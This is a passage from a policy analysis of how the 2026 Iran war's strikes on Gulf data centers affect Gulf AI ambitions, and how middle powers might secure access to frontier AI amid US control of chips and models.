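Iran has also threatened the undersea cables that connect the Gulf to the rest of the world. In *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026), Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs writes that companies that lose a data center normally move their work abroad, but need the cables to do it. He expects that an attack on both data centers and cables would degrade service for weeks or months, though probably not cut it off completely.

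### "The Gulf Still Needs America"

Benaim and Ewers published their essay on May 8, 2026, a month into the cease-fire. They blame Washington for starting the war against Gulf leaders' advice, and they report that strategists in every Gulf state want to loosen or cut ties with the United States. Their answer is that the alternatives are worse:

- Joining the war against Iran would invite more attacks and delay economic projects at home, and Washington might not help with the consequences.
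- A common Gulf front would need more unity than these states have. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were already at odds before the war, and the UAE has since left the oil cartel OPEC. The UAE took nearly as many missiles and drones as the rest of the Gulf combined, while Oman, whose ports lie outside the strait, gained business.
- Separate deals with Tehran may tempt every Gulf state except the UAE, but Iran could demand an extortionate price for safe passage.
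- Russia is tied down in Ukraine. China buys most of Iran's oil and has shown no wish to protect anyone in the region, and reports suggest that both countries helped Iran find American targets, some of them on Gulf soil.
- Countries such as France, India, South Korea and Turkey can each help with weapons, trade or diplomacy, but they cannot replace the whole package of American defense, intelligence and technology.

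The argument about China is the most convincing because the war tested it. Gulf leaders needed air defense, and China did not supply it. Anwar Gargash, who advises the UAE's president, said of the war that "the missiles were Iranian and the defense systems were American."

Benaim and Ewers give AI only a small part of the essay. They argue that the reasons for the deals still hold, because American companies need capital, energy and land, and Gulf leaders want new industries. Builders will have to add backup capacity and protection against missiles and drones. Benaim and Ewers do not estimate the cost or say who would pay, though this could determine whether a Gulf site is still worth building.

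The list of failed alternatives explains why Gulf states need American protection, but not why the United States should keep valuable computers within range of Iran. Benaim and Ewers even expect that instability at home may draw Gulf investors toward safe projects in the United States. If so, American companies could get some of the Gulf's money without building there.

Their case also depends on Washington ending the war and securing free passage through the Strait of Hormuz, neither of which it had done seven months later.

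### "Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf"

Bartnick published the opposing essay on June 11. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy sums it up as "Why the AI build-out was doomed from the start." This is a stronger claim than that the war made the Gulf riskier, because it implies that the original decision was bad and that a lasting peace would not rescue it.

One test of that claim is what investors could have known in 2025. Anyone planning a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi had plenty of warning and should have expected that someone might attack it. In 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and briefly halved the country's oil output. In January 2022, Houthi drones and missiles killed three people in Abu Dhabi. In June 2025, a month after Trump's Gulf tour, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar.

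"Doomed" is harder to support, because AMD's chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by September and construction of Stargate UAE has continued. The record so far supports the weaker claim that planners ignored an obvious risk and now have to face the consequences.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* instead blames the decision to use the sites for American military work as well as business. The IRGC gave a similar reason for its strikes. But Iran also hit airports and oil refineries, so a data center that did no military work might still have been attacked, perhaps just for having an American company's name on it.

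Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute disagrees with the pessimists. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to make people hesitate over the UAE's AI plans. Soliman's July follow-up in *Foreign Policy*, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, addresses two beliefs behind the calls to move AI work out of the Gulf: that the region is too unstable for critical infrastructure, and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. Soliman says both need examining but calls only the second untrue.

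Wartime Ukraine is the obvious precedent for keeping infrastructure running under attack, but it is only partly reassuring for the Gulf. Ukrainian crews put barriers around electrical substations and repaired them quickly after strikes. To protect its data, Ukraine relied heavily on moving it abroad. It changed its law to allow this for government data just before Russia's 2022 invasion, and Amazon helped with the move. Amazon's Gulf customers did much the same in March. Moving data keeps services running but does not protect the data center left behind.

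### What companies, insurers and investors did

Amazon could easily absorb its losses. It waived all March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and later suspended billing there, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026). AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, or about $14 billion a month, so the March waiver cost about 1 percent of a month's revenue. Amazon reported that AWS grew 36.7 percent that quarter, its fastest growth in more than four years.

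A large AI campus would be a much bigger loss, since Stargate UAE alone costs $30 billion. Ordinary insurance may not cover an attack. According to News Quantified's *Amazon.com Inc loses $150M after drones hit*, Tom Harper, a data center specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, told Forbes that policies typically exclude war. Owners must buy separate war cover or carry the risk themselves.

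Cheap electricity does little to offset that risk. Industrial power costs five to six cents per kilowatt-hour in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, about half the American rate, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. A 1 GW site running at full load would save about $480 million a year. If a strike destroyed a tenth of Stargate UAE, the $3 billion loss would cancel about six years of those savings. The better reason to build in the Gulf is that governments there can provide money and power quickly.

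Those reasons seem to have kept many investors interested. In September, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) described Silicon Valley companies as still exploring computing capacity abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing for the business. Humain expanded its Nvidia order in October. Washington also encouraged this, lifting license requirements for many Emirati buyers in the same month that American and Iranian forces resumed their strikes.

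There are also signs of caution. When Foreign Policy asked companies that Iran had threatened about their plans in the region, all of them declined to comment or did not reply. The UAE reportedly plans to spread out its Abu Dhabi campus, its largest AI project, because of the attacks. Soliman is right that the attacks did not stop the build-out, but this plan shows at least a little hesitation.

### Can anyone defend the sites?

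Benaim and Ewers credit Gulf air defenses with intercepting most Iranian missiles and preventing mass casualties. But data centers are large, fixed and hard to hide, and their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not drones. Even if defenders shoot down 95 of every 100 drones, five get through, and two direct hits were enough to cripple AWS in the UAE.

Attacking is also much cheaper than defending. By public estimates, an Iranian Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor, the main American missile for shooting them down, costs about $4 million. Firing 100 Patriots would cost around $400 million, little more than 1 percent of the price of Stargate UAE. Its owners could afford that but might not be able to get the missiles, because Lockheed Martin built only about 600 of the newest type in 2025. Defenders can save Patriots by using guns, jammers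 and cheap interceptor drones against the Shaheds, as Ukraine does.

Spreading a campus over several sites prevents any single strike from destroying all of it. But it gives defenders more places to cover, and sites in the same small country remain within range of the same weapons.

A backup outside the region is safer, and Marks recommends in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that critical services be able to switch to one within minutes. This matters most for governments that have moved their work online. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, for example, has cut offline dealings with the government by 90 percent. Rules that require data to stay in the country can make this harder, so a government may have to choose between those rules and the safety of its data.

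Backups also work better for data than for AI chips. A bank can copy its records to Europe at little cost, but a company that loses 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips has to replace them, and keeping spares in Europe would mean buying twice as many. Training can resume elsewhere from a saved copy of the model, but only if chips are available. Extra protection and backups can therefore probably keep a Gulf government's essential services running through a war, but they're much less likely to keep a giant AI campus at full power.

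### The burden on the US military

A Gulf data center could be defensible and still be a bad deal for the United States if American forces have to defend it. The US military has protected the Gulf for half a century and would bear some of that cost without any data centers, so the relevant cost is what the data centers add.

Gargash's remark about American defense systems leaves this open, because an American-made system may have a Gulf crew. The UAE and Saudi Arabia bought and operate many of their own air defenses. They pay for the interceptors they fire, but they usually order replacements from the factories that supply US forces. Even a Gulf state that pays for everything can therefore make American troops wait longer for missiles.

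An essay in Foreign Affairs accuses the Gulf states of a "lack of seriousness in military affairs." They depend on exports by sea and have long faced the threat of Iranian mines, yet they never built first-class mine-hunting forces and relied on Britain and the United States instead. If they treat data centers the same way, the US military will have to protect those too.

American ownership could add to the pressure to defend the data centers. American companies are due to run most of the chips in the UAE, and the US military already uses AWS. In a future war, a US president would find it hard to leave those sites undefended, even if commanders needed the interceptors for a base or a ship. The Gulf states may welcome that pressure, which was part of the appeal of hosting American companies. But CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks whether their alignment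 with the United States was "the cause of the threat, rather than the cure for it."

Benaim and Ewers propose that Gulf states help develop, finance and manufacture the next generation of missile and drone defenses. Of the ideas in the two essays' dispute, this would do the most to reduce the burden, because it would increase the supply of interceptors instead of dividing the existing stock. But new weapons and factories take years, and Stargate UAE's first 200 MW were due in 2026. Until the new defenses arrive, the campus and the US military will depend on the same scarce interceptors.

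## Middle powers and the limits of sovereign AI

Even a Gulf data center that drones never hit needs chips that Washington controls, and it will mostly run models that American companies own. Many larger countries have the same problem. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) call them middle powers: countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom that have capable governments and big economies but lack the capital, energy and computing power to build frontier models on their own. Anton Leicht is a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Foreign Affairs published the essay on February 10, 2026, eighteen days before the war with Iran began.

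### "The AI Divide"

Winter-Levy and Leicht start from the premise that a country can't stockpile AI before a crisis as it can oil. Each query to a frontier model needs a live connection to servers run by a few Silicon Valley companies, which the US government can order to stop serving a country. This is true of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but less so of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

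They see three weaknesses in the middle powers' position. Washington and Beijing can withdraw access to the best models at will. Job losses and AI-assisted crime will reach the middle powers whether or not they share in the gains. These countries also have little say in how companies develop the technology. A cutoff in early 2026 would have done limited harm because few hospitals or power grids needed frontier AI to function. The potential harm will grow as more of them adopt it.

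The essay puts the American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at 90 percent. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl 2026), published in Foreign Affairs a month earlier, gives American companies roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies about 10, which leaves twice as much for everyone else. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15, which adds up to 90, but it covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Either total supports the essay's main point, but the split between the two countries matters more, because a government that hopes to play Beijing against Washington for computing power is dealing with one very large supplier and one small one.

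The essay offers three strategies for keeping access:

- Bandwagoning means allying closely with one great power to use its AI. Britain is the example, with its regulatory cooperation and infrastructure deals with the United States. The risk is that the patron's goodwill runs out after businesses and ministries have come to rely on its models. In December 2025, Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards.
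- Hedging means courting both powers and making them compete. Malaysia comes closest. This gives cheap access while markets stay open, but a country could lose it if the world splits into blocs.
- A sovereign effort means building enough computing capacity to develop frontier models at home. France says it is doing this, though its energy, computing power and talent fall short. An underfunded attempt could leave a country stuck in an unprofitable second tier.

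Winter-Levy and Leicht leave open which strategy is best. They advise governments to stay ready to switch and to avoid anything that would rule out importing frontier models.

Access alone would leave these countries as customers, so the essay also looks for niches that would make them hard to abandon. A country could supply inputs to AI, such as chipmaking equipment, or provide the factories and robots that turn a model's output into products. It could also specialize in work where people want a human, such as health care or tourism, though this gives it little leverage over others. The best niches are ones that the great powers cannot copy or avoid and that they need continuously, because a country that sells its data once, for example, has nothing left to bargain with.

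ASML is the strongest case. This Dutch company is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and chipmakers need its engineers as well as its machines. But the Netherlands has used this position largely as Washington wished, by refusing to let ASML sell those machines to China. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology. So ASML gives the Dutch a reason to expect good treatment, but they can't freely use it as leverage.

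The authors ask Washington to make bandwagoning attractive. They say it should stop using access to AI as a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes, export products worth having, and set security standards that let it share even sensitive models with allies. This is sensible advice, but a promise not to use access as leverage is hard to believe while Washington can still cut it off.

### Where the Gulf states fit

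Winter-Levy and Leicht take their examples from outside the Gulf, so placing the UAE and Saudi Arabia among their three strategies applies their scheme to countries they did not classify.

The UAE has moved from hedging toward bandwagoning. The shift began in late 2023, when G42 announced that it was cutting ties with China, months before Microsoft invested. In January 2025, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) still treated the UAE as a test case for countries trying to balance the United States and China. Chip agreements in May 2025 tied it more closely to Washington. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, lists the UAE under "align." It calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state," because it traded energy and capital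 for real concessions.

Saudi Arabia hedges more between the United States and China, buying American chips while keeping Huawei in its phone networks. But it can hedge only where China offers an alternative, and Chinese companies cannot yet replace Nvidia's best chips in bulk.

Neither country has a company like ASML. The Gulf's energy meets the essay's test of continuous use, but American companies can also find energy in Canada or Norway. In 2025, Leicht had considered a larger role for the UAE, asking in *Datacenter Delusions* whether it could become an "AI oil state" that rents out computing power as it now sells oil. In the best case, it would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s through 2026 and eventually perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW has room for about 64,000 current chips. Even if each one matches three H100s, that is equivalent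 to under 200,000 H100s, or about a tenth of the 2 million.

Leicht points out that, in a severe conflict between the United States and China, an AI oil state could also threaten to change sides and take its imported chips with it. The threat would work only once, and the chips would then start to age.

### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean anything from keeping data at home to training their own models. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) counted about 40 government-backed projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024 and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. The Trump administration now sells American technology under the same label. Chavez argues that it offers countries control over how they set up and use their AI systems, while American companies and officials keep control of the underlying chips, models and cloud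 software.

The UAE shows how much that leaves out. The times in the table are rough estimates for a complete American cutoff.

| Layer | Who controls it in the UAE | What a cutoff would do |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Emirati state companies | Almost nothing |
| Data center | G42, with American operators | The building keeps working, but spare parts run short over months |
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD design them, and Washington controls exports | Deliveries stop at once; installed chips could run for years |
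| Cloud software | Mostly Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Support and updates stop at once, and services could fail within days |
| Closed frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers | Access ends within hours |
| Open-weight models | Whoever has downloaded them | They keep running but fall behind newer ones |

The UAE is strongest in energy and buildings, which a cutoff would barely affect, and weakest in the models and cloud software that would fail first. Even Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" government cloud, which G42's subsidiary Core42 operates, is built on Microsoft's Azure. A provider can cut off cloud services quickly. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European sanctions, and staff lost their email for about a week.

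The number of chips in the UAE is also a little misleading. American companies are due to run most of them and would have to obey a US order to cut off access. After a complete cutoff, the Emirati government could count on only the fifth reportedly going to G42, running whatever models it had already saved.

A host government could seize the rest, but it would then have to run the machines without support. Similarly, according to Atlantic Council analysis, a government that can give legal orders to a developer can control that developer's models in any country.

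### The Gulf's own models, and France's

The UAE has been building a fallback since 2023. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, released the open-weight Falcon models that year. The largest, Falcon 180B, was among the biggest open models in the world, but the institute trained it on about 4,000 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. G42's Inception unit worked with the UAE's AI university and the American chipmaker Cerebras to build Jais, an Arabic-English model, on a supercomputer in California.

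Later models show that independence depends partly on the model a developer starts from. In September 2025, the university and G42 released K2 Think, a small reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Its successor in early 2026 used the university's own base model instead. The Falcon team also moved to smaller, more efficient models. Saudi Arabia's Humain has ALLaM, which powers an Arabic chatbot. These models can be very useful for Arabic and for government work that officials want to keep in the country, but none of them matches the best American models.

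France has a stronger AI company than the UAE does, but much the same problem with chips. Mistral, the French developer, has commercial customers and Europe's large market behind it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that it has expanded into renting out European computing power and hosting other developers' models, but relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. In "The AI Divide," Winter-Levy and Leicht saw no sign that Mistral or Canada's Cohere was closing the gap.

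### June 2026: Washington withdraws two models

On June 12, four months after the essay appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two frontier models, Mythos 5 and a more limited public version, Fable 5. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. It restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article on the administration's new licensing practice. The administration also pressed OpenAI to temporarily limit access to GPT-5.6.

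Winter-Levy and Leicht were right that access depends on Washington, but they mainly expected a great power to use a cutoff to extract something. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the motive this time was domestic cybersecurity, and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. That is more worrying in one way, because a government can try to negotiate with someone who wants a concession, but Washington was not seeking one from Britain or the UAE. It could keep every promise proposed in the essay and still cut off access again.

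The practical damage was small because the cutoff lasted nineteen days and users still had Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. A longer cutoff covering every American developer would be far worse, and the events of June showed that the legal tools for it exist.

### Pax Silica and the shrinking room to hedge

Pax Silica, a US-led declaration from December 2025, is the closest thing to the alliance the essay recommends. Members promise to cooperate on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing power and models, and the United States promises to try to give trusted partners access to the whole AI stack. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. By September the declaration had 24 signatories, including the European Union, which joined after France initially objected.

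Membership in Pax Silica makes the UAE's energy and capital part of a shared supply chain, so other members would also lose something if Washington cut the UAE off. Chavez thinks such interdependence protects countries more than buying ready-made American AI packages does. But Pax Silica did not prevent the June withdrawal, which affected members and nonmembers alike.

Pax Silica may also make it harder for Gulf states to combine American chips with Chinese partnerships. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The likely target was China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name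 China, and Brookings worries that it could also cover independent projects among American allies.

### Can open-weight models fill the gap?

Chinese developers now publish many of the best open-weight models, and these weaken the claim that nobody can stockpile AI. A country that has downloaded one keeps it even if Beijing or Washington objects. It is unclear how far these models trail the frontier. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a June interview, Leicht put the lag at about four months. He expects it to grow because followers learn partly by training on the outputs of the best models, and they cannot do that with models they cannot use.

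A four-month lag hardly matters for much everyday work. Barczentewicz argues in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that others have less leverage over Europe if it can run "good enough" models under its own control, although some tasks still need frontier models. Cyber defense is probably one of them, since attackers may have the better model.

Dubach (2026) adds in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that downloading the weights removes only one dependency. Hardware, cloud services and updates remain hard to replace. Beijing cannot switch off a model that is already in Abu Dhabi, but it could tell Chinese companies not to publish the next one. Washington might also object to running Chinese models on American chips. Chavez notes that Washington's sovereign AI offer leaves open whether this is allowed.

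### Should middle powers build their own frontier model?

After the June withdrawal, Leicht reexamined the sovereign strategy. *The Moonshot* estimates that a joint project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centers would take $275 billion to $300 billion, staff $65 billion, and subsidies and payments to maintain voter support another $80 billion. The European Union, Canada and Australia would likely be the first members. If Washington blocked the chip sales, the members would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia needs.

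Leicht rejects cheaper versions of sovereign AI, arguing that if Washington blocks access to the best models, a model that trails them is no substitute, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This argument overlooks temporary cutoffs like the one that occurred, which lasted nineteen days. A model a few months behind would have been good enough to keep most services running during that time. Mistral and the Emirati models therefore have some value as insurance, even if they never catch up.

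Leicht's project would need 5 to 6 GW of power, about the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. So the UAE, unusually for a middle power, might be able to supply the site and a good part of the money. But it would need American consent to get the chips, and Leicht wants a coalition of liberal democracies, which the UAE is not. He doubts that even those democracies will build it, since no treasury is likely to spend so much on a speculative project with no clear customers.

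He had earlier favored a more modest approach. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and might even lead. He still prefers access deals, and in the June interview he suggests making them with American companies instead of Washington, so that the companies lobby for their host countries if US officials threaten to cut off access.

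### Is "leverage" just dependence?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks such deals are a trap. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's later essay, "Alliance Engine," which proposes joining American models to European factories. The division of labor in "The AI Divide," which she does not target, rests on a similar bargain. She says that once a manufacturer has built its operations around an American model, it has no alternative, and the American company can take most of the profit. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, adds that long-term contracts almost never hold as circumstances change.

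The June withdrawal supports part of this. EuroStack, a campaign for European technology, doubts that a promise of access would survive an executive order, and Anthropic's new foreign customers lost access to Mythos within two weeks. But Caffarra also says open-weight models have nearly caught up. If they have, a factory does have an alternative, provided it designs its systems to allow switching.

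Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues for importing AI, because Europeans have done well enough from American software, and Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by using foreign technology. The history is encouraging, though those three also learned to make things that others needed.

The Gulf's bargain gives the UAE some protection that Caffarra's European factory would lack. Because the UAE hosts expensive American machines on its own land, each side could hurt the other. A German manufacturer, by contrast, would hand over know-how that it could not take back.

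### Pooling demand, and planning for different futures

Brookings suggests that middle powers use their purchasing rather than try to match American investment. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories." If Europe, Japan and South Korea committed part of their purchasing to each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against those orders and build. Brookings would start with power grids, hospitals, telecommunications and defense, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

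This is easier to imagine than a $500 billion frontier model, and governments have already budgeted much of the money. But the buyers would still be short of chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings proposes building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. The Gulf states could buy from such a coalition, but they have fewer factories to contribute.

The value of all this depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) outlines four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models lead cheap or open alternatives. It calls them "Chokepoint World," "Tiered Access," "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage."

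In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and one company or a small group pulls far ahead. Rivals cannot copy its models, and Washington restricts who may use them. Other countries then need something the United States cannot do without. The authors think such leverage helps in almost every future, but most in this one. For the Gulf states, gaining it would mean making their electricity supply and data centers hard to replace before American companies have built enough elsewhere.
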